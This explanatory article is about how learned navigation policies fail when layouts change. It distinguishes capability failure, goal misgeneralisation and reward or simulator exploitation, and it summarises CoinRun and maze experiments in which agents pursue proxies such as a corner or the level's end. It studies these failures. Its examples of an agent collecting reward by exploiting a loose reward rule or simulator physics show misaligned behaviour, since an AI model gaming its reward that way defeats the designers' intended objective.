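# Navigation policies that exploit regularities of their training layouts, and why they fail when the layout changes

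## Navigation policies, rewards and changes of layout

A navigation policy is a learned rule that maps an agent's observations, such as camera images or laser scans, to actions, such as turning left or driving forward. Engineers train these policies for mobile robots and simulated agents, usually by trial and error in a simulator. The training maps always have regularities. The goal may always be in the same corner, the halls may have no inner walls, or collisions may have milder consequences in the simulator than on a real floor. A policy can get full reward by relying on such a regularity, and this doesn't show until the layout changes. The policy may then crash, get stuck, or drive to the wrong place without colliding with anything. These failures need different fixes, and telling them apart requires a few terms from reinforcement learning and a small map.

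### An episode, and how a policy learns from it

Training and testing are divided into episodes, each of which is one attempt at one task, from a start position to a stopping condition. *Habitat* (2019), the paper on a fast simulator of indoor scenes, gives a full example. The simulator places a cylindrical agent, 0.2 m wide and 1.5 m tall, at a random spot in a building and supplies the coordinates of a goal. After every action the agent receives an idealised GPS and compass reading and, depending on the version, a colour image, a depth image (the distance to each visible surface), both or neither. It can turn left or right by 10 degrees, move forward 0.25 m, or stop. The episode succeeds only if the agent takes the stop action within 0.2 m of the goal, and it fails if the agent has not done so after 500 actions.

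The reward is a number that the training program assigns to each step. In Habitat it is the distance to the goal before the step, minus the distance after it, minus 0.01, with a bonus of 10 for reaching the goal. A full step in the right direction therefore has a reward of 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24, and a turn on the spot has a reward of −0.01. Rewards for getting closer to the goal are called distance rewards. Habitat supplies them only in the training buildings. In a test building the agent still receives observations, but it receives no reward that could correct its policy when it heads the wrong way.

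Reinforcement learning methods adjust a policy to raise its return, the sum of rewards over an episode. Most methods discount later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, with γ a little below 1. Shorter routes to a reward therefore give a slightly higher return. The book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates that, at γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17.

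Many navigation systems use an actor-critic method, which trains two functions together. The actor is the policy, and it alone steers the robot. The critic estimates the return still to come from the present situation. When an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, the training program makes that action more likely in similar situations; when it turns out worse, less likely. This comparison gives a steadier learning signal than the raw return. Because the critic is fitted to the same training episodes as the actor, it can also learn their regularities, so it is not an independent check on the policy.

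An agent in a building usually observes only the view from where it stands, a limitation called partial observability. The same view of a door may occur in a dozen places, each requiring a different turn, and a policy that responds only to the current view must act the same way in all of them. The usual remedies are to feed in the last few observations together or to use a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the past. *Beyond Specialization* (Jestel, Bach and colleagues, 2026) tested both on a small wheeled robot with a laser scanner. In a maze-like arena, the policy that received three stacked scans drove into a dead end, came back out, and drove into the same dead end again. The recurrent policy entered that dead end once, briefly explored another, and went on to the goal. Those were single runs, but recurrence also helped in simulation, raising success from 70.3% to 81.0%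 in a comparison on 1,000 mazes.

### One floor plan, five changes

For navigation, it is useful to treat a map as a graph, which is a set of places with a link wherever the agent can pass directly from one to another. Here is a floor of six rooms, each 4 m square, with gaps for doorways.

```
+-------+-------+-------+
|       |       |       |
|   A   |   B       C   |
|       |       |       |
+--   --+--   --+-------+
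|       |       |       |
|   D       E       F   |
|       |       |       |
+-------+-------+-------+
```

The graph has five links: A–D, D–E, E–B, B–C and E–F. Suppose a robot starts in A, the goal is in B, and distances are measured between room centres. The straight-line distance from A to B is 4 m, but the path distance is 12 m because the only route is A–D–E–B. The straight-line distance can increase even as the robot gets closer to the goal along this route. As the robot drives from A down to D, the path distance falls from 12 m to 8 m while the straight-line distance rises from 4 m to about 5.7 m.

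How often this matters depends on the buildings. The Habitat team measured an episode's difficulty by the ratio of path distance to straight-line distance, which is 3 here. In 37% of the episodes they first generated for one set of buildings, the ratio was at most 1.1, so the robot could drive nearly straight to the goal. The team removed most of these episodes, which reduced their share to 10%, and reported that every score looked inflated without this filter. Even on the filtered episodes, a robot following a hand-written rule to turn towards the goal and drive forward reached it 23% of the time in those buildings and 12% in a second set with larger scenes.

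*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes differences between training and test using a "context", which includes everything that stays fixed during an episode but may vary between episodes. The context determines where the agent starts, what its moves lead to, what it observes, and what earns reward. A layout distribution is the part of this description that concerns maps, and consists of the possible maps and their probabilities. Each of the following cases changes one thing on the floor plan.

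| Change | What stays the same | What differs for the agent | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal lies in F instead of B | Rooms, doorways, a 12 m route | Where the reward arrives | Goal-placement shift |
| A new doorway joins A and B | The goal, the 4 m straight line | Which moves are possible; the path shrinks to 4 m | Topology shift |
| Touching a wall stops the robot, where before it slid along | Map, goal, images | The result of a move that hits a wall | Change of collision physics; conduct that paid only under the simulator's rule is a simulator exploit |
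| Grey paint replaces red in room B | Map, goal, physics | The image from the same spot | Change of appearance; a policy that steered by the red relied on a shortcut |
| The camera sits lower or covers a narrower angle | The whole building | The image from the same spot | Sensing shift |

"Shortcut" here means a type of cue, not a short route. The cue predicts the right action in training, is easier to learn than the intended rule, and fails when conditions change.

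According to the survey, when engineers move a policy from a simulator to a real robot, the dynamics, the observations and the spread of situations generally all change at once, while the reward probably does not. If the robot then fails, one or more of these changes caused it, but the failure alone does not show which.

### Success rate and SPL

The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal under the task's rules, which vary considerably. Habitat requires the agent to stop within 0.2 m of the goal. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended a default threshold of twice the agent's body width. For tasks where the agent follows spoken or written directions, *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives 3 m as the typical threshold.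 A 70% success rate under one rule is therefore weak evidence of the rate under another. Anderson and colleagues also insisted that the agent signal when it has finished, so that passing through the goal on the way elsewhere does not count.

Success rate ignores detours. For that reason the same group proposed SPL, success weighted by path length:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓᵢ is the shortest path from start to goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. Suppose the robot on the floor plan makes two attempts at B. On the first it overshoots into C, turns back and stops in B after 20 m; on the second it never arrives. Its success rate is 50%, and its SPL is ½ × (12/20 + 0) = 0.30.

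Agents that behave quite differently can have the same SPL. An agent that takes the shortest route in half its episodes and fails the rest has an SPL of 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that pausing and turning in place do not lower SPL, and that the shortest path is often not the fastest for a robot with momentum. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) warns against comparing SPL between datasets whose shortest paths differ much in length, because an agent can waste more movement on a long route and still get the same score.

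Still, success rate and SPL together separate some cases that would look similar on either one alone. If the new doorway between A and B is opened, a policy that always drives A–D–E–B still succeeds every time, but its SPL drops from 1 to 4/12, or 0.33. If that doorway is walled up, a policy that learned to drive straight through it scores zero on both measures.

### Three ways to go wrong

A policy can score well by exploiting a flaw in the reward or the simulator. Suppose the designers of the six-room task give the arrival bonus whenever the robot stops within 3 m of the goal in a straight line. A robot that stops against the wall inside A is a little over 2 m from the centre of B, so it collects the bonus while still three doorways from the goal. Anderson and colleagues advised measuring closeness along the shortest path for this sort of reason. In a simulator exploit the flaw is in the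 physics, as when an agent gains ground by sliding along walls that would stop a real robot. In both cases the score stays high in any test that repeats the flaw. The problem becomes visible only when someone measures what they actually wanted or runs the policy on a physical robot.

In a **capability failure**, the policy loses its skill in the new environment. Jestel and colleagues trained one policy only on open maps with scattered obstacles. It succeeded 99.5% of the time on new maps of that kind, but only 3.3% of the time on mazes. In the other 96.7% of maze runs it collided, because it drove straight at the goal and did not evade the walls. The physical robot hit the dividing wall for the same reason. The policy headed for the right goal but could not get around walls. A change in the agent's observations can have a similar effect. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues,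 2022) describes an agent that could cross a 3D landscape full of obstacles but got stuck near one edge of the map when its observations were flipped upside down.

In **goal misgeneralisation**, the policy keeps its navigation skill but pursues the wrong goal, although the training reward was correct. If the goal was in B throughout training and is now in F, the policy drives A–D–E–B as well as before and stops in the wrong room. The route to F is also 12 m, so the difficulty of the drive cannot explain the failure. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced this result in generated mazes and proposed a formal test of whether a recorded route looks more like the pursuit of some goal or like a fixed routine.

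In a second example from Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, and during training a partner that knew the order often led the way. When a new partner visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it past the obstacles and accumulated penalties, even though its observations included the rewards it had just received. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random, in an environment where incompetent agents usually scored about zero.

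Langosco and colleagues use the reward score to distinguish reward exploitation from goal misgeneralisation. An agent that exploits a badly specified reward scores high on that reward, while an agent whose goal has misgeneralised scores low on it in the new environment. Capability failure also produces a low score there, so success rate and SPL cannot be used to distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation. A robot that crashes into the wall of A and a robot that parks in B both get zero. Separating the two cases requires other records, such as collision counts, timeouts and above all the robot's final position.

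The distinction matters in practice. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world responds to its actions. A better model should reduce capability failures, but if the agent misjudges which outcomes are worth reaching, it will also reach the wrong ones more reliably. The categories can also overlap. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a designer can write a flawed reward and also get a policy that generalises badly from it.

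### Two things called a "learned reward"

Researchers use the phrase "learned reward" for two different things. One is an inferred reward, a function that assigns a number to each place or move. Researchers fit this function to demonstrations, such as recordings of a robot driving from A to B, or to people's choices between two routes. They can then print its value for all six rooms or train a new policy on it.

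The other is a behavioural objective, the reward that a trained agent's behaviour appears to optimise. Nobody fitted it, and under the definition that Shah and colleagues use, the network need not represent a goal internally. A behavioural objective is an observer's description, and several descriptions may fit the same behaviour. While the goal stays in B, "drives to the goal" and "drives to the room above E" account for the agent's routes equally well. If the goal moves to F, at most one of them still fits. The intended objective, by contrast, is the reward that the designers trained on and want the agent to pursue.

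Langosco and colleagues compare this ambiguity to a known difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers rewards from demonstrations, where more than one reward function can explain the same behaviour. The difference is that an inferred reward can be wrong even though the demonstrator drove perfectly, while a behavioural objective can be wrong even though the training reward was perfect. A wrong behavioural objective can also lead to a wrong inferred reward. If a robot always drives to room B, anyone who infers a reward from recordings of it may well get a function that places the value on room B, whatever the robot's designers meant it to find.

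## Why a narrow set of layouts leaves the goal undetermined

Recordings of a robot that always drives to room B mislead anyone who tries to infer its purpose from them. The training process has the same problem, because the robot only ever receives the reward in room B. Although the reward is correct, it doesn't determine what the robot will do when the goal is somewhere else.

### Two objectives, one training history

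Let R be the reward for reaching the goal and R′ the reward for reaching room B. While the goal stays in B, both assign the same number to every step of every route the robot can drive. The learning algorithm receives only these numbers, and uses them to compute returns, the critic's targets, and each policy update. If an engineer replaced R with R′ and restarted training with the same random seed, all of these values would be the same, and so would the final network. The policy therefore cannot depend on which reward the designers meant.

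Bayes' rule leads to the same result. The training data are equally probable under "the reward is for the goal" and "the reward is for room B", so the odds between these hypotheses stay the same no matter how many episodes the training includes.

When the goal moves to F, the robot's behaviour depends on the learner's inductive biases, meaning everything about the network and the training algorithm that makes some rules easier to learn than others. These biases may happen to favour the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues describe their mazes and the platform game CoinRun as underspecified in this way, and conclude that goal misgeneralisation is unavoidable there if the biases don't match the intended behaviour.

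The two rewards don't even have to be equal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. In CoinRun, the character starts on the far left and a coin lies on the far right. A proxy that rewards every step to the right would differ from the true reward almost all the time, because the true reward comes only at the coin. But a character that gets to the right-hand end as fast as possible also gets the coin as fast as possible, so training on such levels never penalises it. The definition allows a policy that is optimal for the true goal to do badly on the proxy, but this doesn't affect the argument.

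### What a rare exception costs

Now suppose that a fraction e of the training levels does separate the two goals, and that in those levels a policy following the proxy gets D less than one following the true goal. In all other levels the two do equally well. The average cost of following the proxy is

(1 − e) × 0 + e × D = eD.

In the version of CoinRun that Langosco and colleagues used, collecting the coin gives a reward of 10, so D is 10 if the agent misses the coin altogether. With e = 1%, an otherwise flawless agent that follows the proxy averages 9.9 per episode instead of 10.

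Returns are noisy, so a difference of 0.1 is easy to miss. Suppose the policy also crashes in 10% of episodes for reasons unrelated to the goal. Each return is then either 10 or 0, with a standard deviation of 3, and the average over n episodes has a standard error of 3/√n. The difference of 0.1 reaches two standard errors only after 3,600 episodes, and the policy would have to stay fixed throughout. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) used 65,536 time steps of CoinRun for each round of updates. An optimal agent needed 50 to 500 steps per level, so a round would contain roughly 130 to 1,300 episodes, with a standard error between 0.26 and 0.08. At e = 1%, between one and 13 of those episodes would take place in an exceptional level.

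A single exceptional episode could contribute more than the average suggests, because the reward difference there is the full 10. But the agent gets that reward only if it comes across the goal. If a policy that heads for B finds a goal in F by chance in 5% of the exceptional episodes, the agent gets the higher reward once in 2,000 episodes. The more firmly the policy heads for B, the less often this happens. Even without this complication, *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) describes the gradients that train a policy as "notoriously sparse and high-variance".

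This argument assumes imperfect training. A method that found the exact maximum of the average return would avoid the proxy for any e above zero, since 9.9 is less than 10, but at e = 0 even perfect optimisation would not rule the proxy out.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turned this reasoning into a theorem. They scale returns between 0 and 1 and assume that training finds some policy whose average return is within a margin ε of the best. If the fraction of distinguishing levels is no larger than ε, at least one policy within the margin pursues the proxy in every level. Suppose 1% of training levels and 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing, and following the proxy can reduce the return by more than 0.5 in each of those deployment levels. The policy loses at most 0.01 in average return during training but can lose more than 0.45 in deployment. The theorem shows only that such a policy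 exists. Whether training finds it depends on the inductive biases, which the theorem leaves out.

The same researchers tested this in small generated mazes, where a simulated mouse learned from a fixed mix of levels. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. When the cheese was usually in one corner, the mouse kept going to the corner until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the cheese was usually on a dish, the mouse learned to pursue the cheese with only about 1% distinguishing levels. Both tasks gave a reward of 1 for the cheese, so eD was about the same at any given share, but the thresholds differed by a factor of ten. eD alone is therefore a poor predictor of when the mouse will pursue the cheese. Noise doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either, since much longer training with the dish made the mouse only slightly more robust. The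 reason may be that a policy that has settled on the proxy seldom encounters the better reward, however long it trains.

### When does an agent learn a proxy?

Langosco and colleagues propose two conditions for goal misgeneralisation, which they consider necessary but not sufficient, even together. The training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective in training but diverge from it in the new environment.

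They argue for diversity because, without it, reinforcement learning tends to produce memorised action sequences that break down under any change. This is reasonable for an agent that learns to move from scratch, but it is too strong as a strict requirement, as one of their own examples shows. They consider a policy that solves a single maze with a fixed start and goal. When the maze changes, the policy might go to the goal's old position from anywhere, repeat its old route and flounder once off it, or find the goal wherever it is. They generated routes of each kind to test their formal criterion for goal-directed behaviour, so the example shows that these outcomes are possible but not how often training leads to each.

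Navigation skill can also come from sources other than diverse training. Suppose a robot has a hand-written route planner and a learned component that only picks the destination. If that component was trained only on goals in room B, the robot can drive competently to the wrong room on a new floor plan, even though its training had no diversity. Goal misgeneralisation requires a skill that still works after the layout changes, and diverse training is the usual way to get one.

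The requirement for a proxy is much harder to dispute, because it almost follows from the definitions. The agent did well in training, so whatever it appears to pursue must have gone together with the reward. "Correlates" is a loose word for this, though. In CoinRun, moving right hardly correlates step by step with getting the coin, which happens once per level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a more exact condition, that a policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the goal.

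The maze experiments also show why the two conditions don't suffice. When the mouse trained on varied mazes and the proxy worked in 99% of them, it adopted the proxy if that was the corner but not if it was the dish. Similarly, Langosco and colleagues found that misplacing the coin in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, although going right still led to the coin in the other 98%.

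Langosco and colleagues give two reasons why agents learn proxies. A proxy may depend on features that are simpler than those of the intended objective, or that the network is biased towards. To reach the upper right corner of a maze, a policy only has to head up and right and get around walls, whereas to find the cheese it must also pick out a small object in the image. A proxy may also be denser, meaning that it offers the agent something to gain more often. For instance, an agent may find keys that open chests long before it opens its first chest.

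The argument from density doesn't explain how a dense proxy could help the agent learn when the training program never rewards the proxy. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when trained on a proxy, but those agents were rewarded for the proxy. Here, the proxy probably helps through the critic, which learns high estimates for situations that usually precede a reward. The actor then gets credit for reaching those situations before any reward arrives. Picking up a key can therefore work like a reward, even though only chests are rewarded.

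### Memorised levels

With too few training levels, an agent may never acquire a skill that could serve a wrong goal, because it can learn what to do in each level separately. Cobbe and colleagues measured this in 2018 by training agents on different numbers of levels and testing them on new levels from the same generator. Besides CoinRun, they used random mazes of 3 to 25 cells a side, in which the agent saw only the 9 × 9 patch of cells around it. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

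| Training levels | CoinRun, training | CoinRun, new levels | Mazes, training | Mazes, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Unbounded | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

The gap closed in both games, but the mazes took far more levels. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that mazes are harder to generalise in because they require memory. The number of levels needed also depends on the network. A smaller network solved only 87.6% of new CoinRun levels after training on 16,000.

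A year later, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the comparison to Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. The researchers also trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, in which each level started only after the agent had finished the previous one. In most games the agents became competent on the first several levels, but a test with the levels shuffled showed that they had learned almost nothing of general use.

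These results are old, and the exact counts are specific to the networks and training budgets of the time. They still give a robotics team that trains in a few dozen buildings a rough sense of scale.

### Uncertainty that the agent cannot observe

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) gives a more general account of what goes wrong with a finite training set. Its example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. The robot can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in every zoo, or read a map that always shows the right enclosure. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5% of the time, looking through the windows would have been better.

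The map contains everything the robot needs, so by the usual definition the task is fully observed. But the robot has seen too few maps to know how to read all new ones, and so the otters' location is in effect hidden from it. Ghosh and colleagues formalise this as an "epistemic POMDP". A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of a task with partial observability, and "epistemic" refers to the agent's lack of knowledge. The construction has three steps:

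1. Take all environments M that are consistent with the training data, with their probabilities P(M | training data).
2. At the start of each episode, draw one of these environments and keep it fixed until the episode ends.
3. Let the agent observe its state in that environment, but not which environment it is in.

A policy's average return in this construction equals its expected return at test time if the prior probabilities are right. The best policy generally needs memory, because everything that happens during an episode is evidence about which environment the agent is in. The best policy without memory generally acts partly at random.

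Ghosh and colleagues used a guessing game to demonstrate the problem. An agent saw a picture of a clothing item and guessed its label, losing a point for each wrong guess until it got the label right. A standard algorithm learned to give one fixed answer per picture, so on new pictures it either got the label at once or repeated the same mistake until time ran out. Agents that ruled out wrong answers, or guessed at random after the first mistake, scored the same in training but did better on new pictures. The laser-guided robot that Jestel and colleagues tested had a similar problem when it went back into the same dead end.

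In Procgen's maze game with only 50 training levels, the average return on new mazes fell during training and ended below that of the untrained policy, which moved at random. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this decline by training four policies on overlapping samples of the levels, with a penalty for disagreement, and combining them so that any action favoured by one of the four remained possible. With 200 training levels, this ensemble clearly beat the standard method on new levels in three of four games, including the maze, and matched it in the fourth. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines ensembles of policies that learn by copying another policy, also with a fixed set of training contexts and separate contexts for testing.

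The theory also explains an earlier result from CoinRun, where Cobbe and colleagues found that making the agent's actions more random during training helped on new levels more than any other regularisation method they tried. Ghosh and colleagues warn that adding randomness can also fail badly, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent should be in each situation.

They also prove that a policy can be optimal in nearly every possible environment and still be a bad choice. Suppose an action earns 1 per step in 99% of the environments that fit the training data, and loses c in the remaining 1%. Always taking it earns 0.99 − 0.01c per step on average, which is negative once c exceeds 99. At c = 199 the average is −1, while a policy that takes the action only half the time loses 0.5. This is the eD calculation again, with D large enough that the rare loss outweighs the usual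 gain. For a physical robot, a collision could cause a loss of this kind.

### Critics that recognise the level

Training the critic can also cause memorisation. Raileanu and Fergus compare two levels of Ninja, another Procgen game, whose opening views differ essentially only in the colours of the background and walls. In both, the correct action is to move right. A trained agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other, and the reward at the end is 10. With a discount of γ = 0.99, the opening view is worth about 7.9 in the short level and 6.1 in the long one. To predict these values accurately, the critic has to tell the levels apart, which it can do from the background colour alone.

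The colour is irrelevant to choosing an action. But when agents learn from images, the actor and critic usually share most of one network, so the policy can also use features that help predict the value. A navigation critic could similarly learn to associate a certain wallpaper with a short route to the goal.

Raileanu and Fergus checked this by training agents with PPO, an actor-critic method, on 200 to 10,000 levels. With more training levels, the agents did better on new levels while the critic's error increased. This is weak evidence on its own, since more levels would make values harder to memorise and policies more general even if neither affected the other.

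Their intervention is more convincing. They gave the critic its own network and trained the policy network to predict the advantage instead of the value. The advantage is how much better an action is than what the policy would normally do, and it depends less on the number of steps left. On a scale where PPO scores 100, the new method averaged 162 on new levels across all 16 games, and the strongest competing method averaged 152. On the training levels, the competing method did better, with 145 against the new method's 131. A variant with a separate critic that still trained the policy network to predict values did worse on new levels in the four games where they tried it, so the separate critic alone doesn't explain the gain.

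Later work supports the idea that actors and critics need different features. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured what the networks encode in Procgen. When the actor and critic were separated, the actor's features carried more information about which action led from one observation to the next, and less about how successive observations relate. The critic's features changed in the opposite way.

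### Few levels, or many levels with one regularity

A training set can seem to lack diversity because it has too few levels or because its levels are all alike in one respect, but adding levels from the same generator helps only with the first problem. If 1% of the levels that a generator produces separate the goal from the proxy, a training set of 100 levels has a 37% chance of containing none of them. With 1,000 levels, the chance is below one in 20,000. If the generator never produces such a level, a training set of any size will contain none.

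The regularity can also be unrelated to the goal. The policy of Jestel and colleagues that crashed in mazes had already mastered open maps but had no practice with long walls, so more open maps could hardly have helped it.

Engineers can find out which problem an agent has by testing it first on new levels from the same generator, then on levels that break a suspected regularity. A drop in performance on the first set suggests that the agent memorised its training levels. If performance drops only on the second set, the agent probably relies on the regularity.

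Standard benchmarks usually test agents only on new levels. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for example, treats a CoinRun agent trained on an unbounded set of levels as the gold standard of generalisation. That standard is sensible for detecting memorisation. In the 2018 experiments, the agent trained this way encountered about 2 million different levels and solved 98.3% of new ones. But the coin was at the far right of every level, so an agent that looked for the coin and an agent that just went right could both have got that score.

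## Maze experiments in which agents learned a place instead of a goal

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun to test whether an agent looks for the coin or just runs right. They also moved the cheese in a maze and ran two more experiments, one with coloured objects and one with keys. In all four experiments, the agents could still find their way around but usually went to the wrong place or collected the wrong thing.

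All four games were modified versions of Procgen games. By default, each agent trained with PPO on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. Procgen agents need roughly 10,000 levels to do well on new levels of the same kind, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the results. The agents chose each move from the current image alone.

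### Cheese in the corner

In the original maze game, a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese at a random spot. The game generates each maze randomly with Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two cells. Langosco and colleagues trained the mouse in mazes with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then tested it with the cheese at random spots again. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner.

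This is a goal-placement shift. The walls differ from one maze to the next, but the same generator produces the training and test mazes. The mouse still found its way to the corner in test mazes it had never been in, so the new walls didn't cause the failure. A topology shift would require a different kind of maze, such as one with loops or open halls, and the experiment doesn't show how the mouse would do there.

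There is only one route to the corner, and the cheese sometimes lies on it, so the mouse's path shows which of the two it is pursuing only when the cheese is in a side branch. Saying that the mouse ignored the cheese is a little too strong, since *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), a later study of the same network, found that it sometimes goes to the corner and sometimes to the cheese.

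Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and enlarged that region from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the agents did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because going to the corner no longer reliably gets the cheese once the region is larger than one cell.

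The agents may have learned to go to the corner and then look for the cheese nearby. Similarly, if the goal on the six-room floor plan alternated between B and C in training, a robot could drive to B, continue to C if necessary, and never learn to look in F. Abdel Sadek and colleagues got a similar result when some of their training mazes had the cheese near the corner instead of in it. Ordinary training scored low at every region size they tried.

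### A coin at the end of the level

During CoinRun training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random reachable spots, the agent generally skipped it and ran to the end. They then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the levels. A 2% share, which would be about 2,000 of the usual 100,000 training levels, was enough to greatly reduce goal misgeneralisation, and larger shares reduced it further.

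Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure separately. In a capability failure, the agent died or got stuck, so it reached neither the coin nor the end of the level. In goal misgeneralisation, it reached the end but missed the coin. In slides on the same work, they illustrated capability failure by changing the contrast of the agent's images.

Even an agent that ignores the coin sometimes hits it by accident, so the experiment also measured how often this happened when the coin was invisible. The agent that had trained with every coin at the end missed visible coins less often than this baseline would predict. The coin therefore seems to have affected the agent's movements somewhat, although the agent had never needed to look for one in training.

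Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a recurrent network, and averaged the results over ten training runs with 1,000 test episodes each. Their agent scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible, so the coin had little or no effect in their version. When they spread the training coins evenly over the last 20% of the level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

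The problem is much easier to fix in CoinRun than in the corner mazes, possibly because of how the games differ. A CoinRun character starts on the left and passes most of the level on its way to the end, so "run right and take any coin on the way" is a good rule wherever the coin lies. An agent could learn this rule from a few exceptional levels and still run right by habit. In a maze, the route to the corner bypasses most side branches, so a similar rule would usually miss the cheese. If this explanation is correct, the 2% result shows that an agent easily learns to take coins, but not that it has stopped running right by habit. A level with the character in the middle and the coin to its left would test whether it has.

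### The actor and the critic learned different goals

The original CoinRun agent could have been heading for a tall wall rather than running to the right, because the coin was always next to one in training. Langosco and colleagues examined this possibility in the critic and then in the actor.

They gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Discounting explains little of the increase, because with their γ of 0.999, a reward 100 steps away still has 90% of its value. The critic may also have learned that a character near the end has few chances left to die. Maps of which pixels most affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. The researchers used only the strength of these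 effects because the direction was hard to interpret. For example, buzzsaws kill the character but sometimes appeared to raise the estimate.

They then made the end wall permeable. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked while the agent was just left of the wall, so if the actor were pursuing what the critic valued, the agent should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. It reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. This puts the true rate of stopping below 2.6% at 95% confidence.

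The actor and critic could disagree, even though the critic's estimates train the actor, because nothing lay beyond the wall in training and the actor never received a correction there. The actor only had to learn which way to move, and right was nearly always a good choice. The critic had to predict how much reward was still to come, and the wall is a good sign that the coin is close. Langosco and colleagues conclude that actor and critic have different inductive biases, and that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values. Engineers therefore can't rely on a critic's estimates to predict where a robot will go.

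### Colour, shape and the random seed

In the second maze experiment, the goal was a yellow diagonal line placed at random even in training, so the agent couldn't use location as a proxy for it. For the test, Langosco and colleagues replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line. In mazes where the agent could reach the gem without passing through the red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points). It occasionally got stuck in a corner but otherwise navigated well. This counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the designers meant the agent to find lines rather than yellow things.

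Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this result by training over 1,000 agents. They first noticed a flaw in the images. The program shrinks each image from 512 to 64 pixels a side before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about 50% of the time and gems about 20%. If the objects disappeared independently, and an agent went to the only one it could see but picked at random when it could see both or neither, it would go to the gem 65% of the time even with no preference for colour. The flaw could therefore explain part of the 89%, but probably not all of it.

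The researchers redrew the objects and used 5 × 5 mazes without dead ends, which cut training from 40 hours to 40 minutes per agent. They then trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determined the network's initial weights and the training levels. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most agents went to the gem, as in the original experiment. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went to the line.

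The proposed explanation is that an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel of an image, because computer images store red, green and blue separately and pure yellow is full red plus full green. If the agent uses the red channel, a green line doesn't stand out, so it goes to the gem. If it uses the green channel, it can detect both objects and may go to the line.

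To check this, the researchers gave agents trained on black backgrounds a choice between a red and a green line, and the agents split roughly evenly. An agent's choice in this test accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line. Much of the apparent preference for colour over shape therefore seems to come from an arbitrary choice of colour channel, although the relationship was weaker than the researchers had expected.

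Researchers trained 512 agents to find a white line, varying just the random seed. Only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An engineer who retrains a policy with a new seed can't assume that earlier test results still apply.

Shape can be a stronger cue than colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used 8 × 8 mazes with goal objects in three colours and four shapes. They trained 12 agents on a single goal object each, and another 96 on one object followed by a second. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, with 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. Overall, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The gem experiment used different objects and images, so both results can be right, but together they show that maze agents don't always go by colour.

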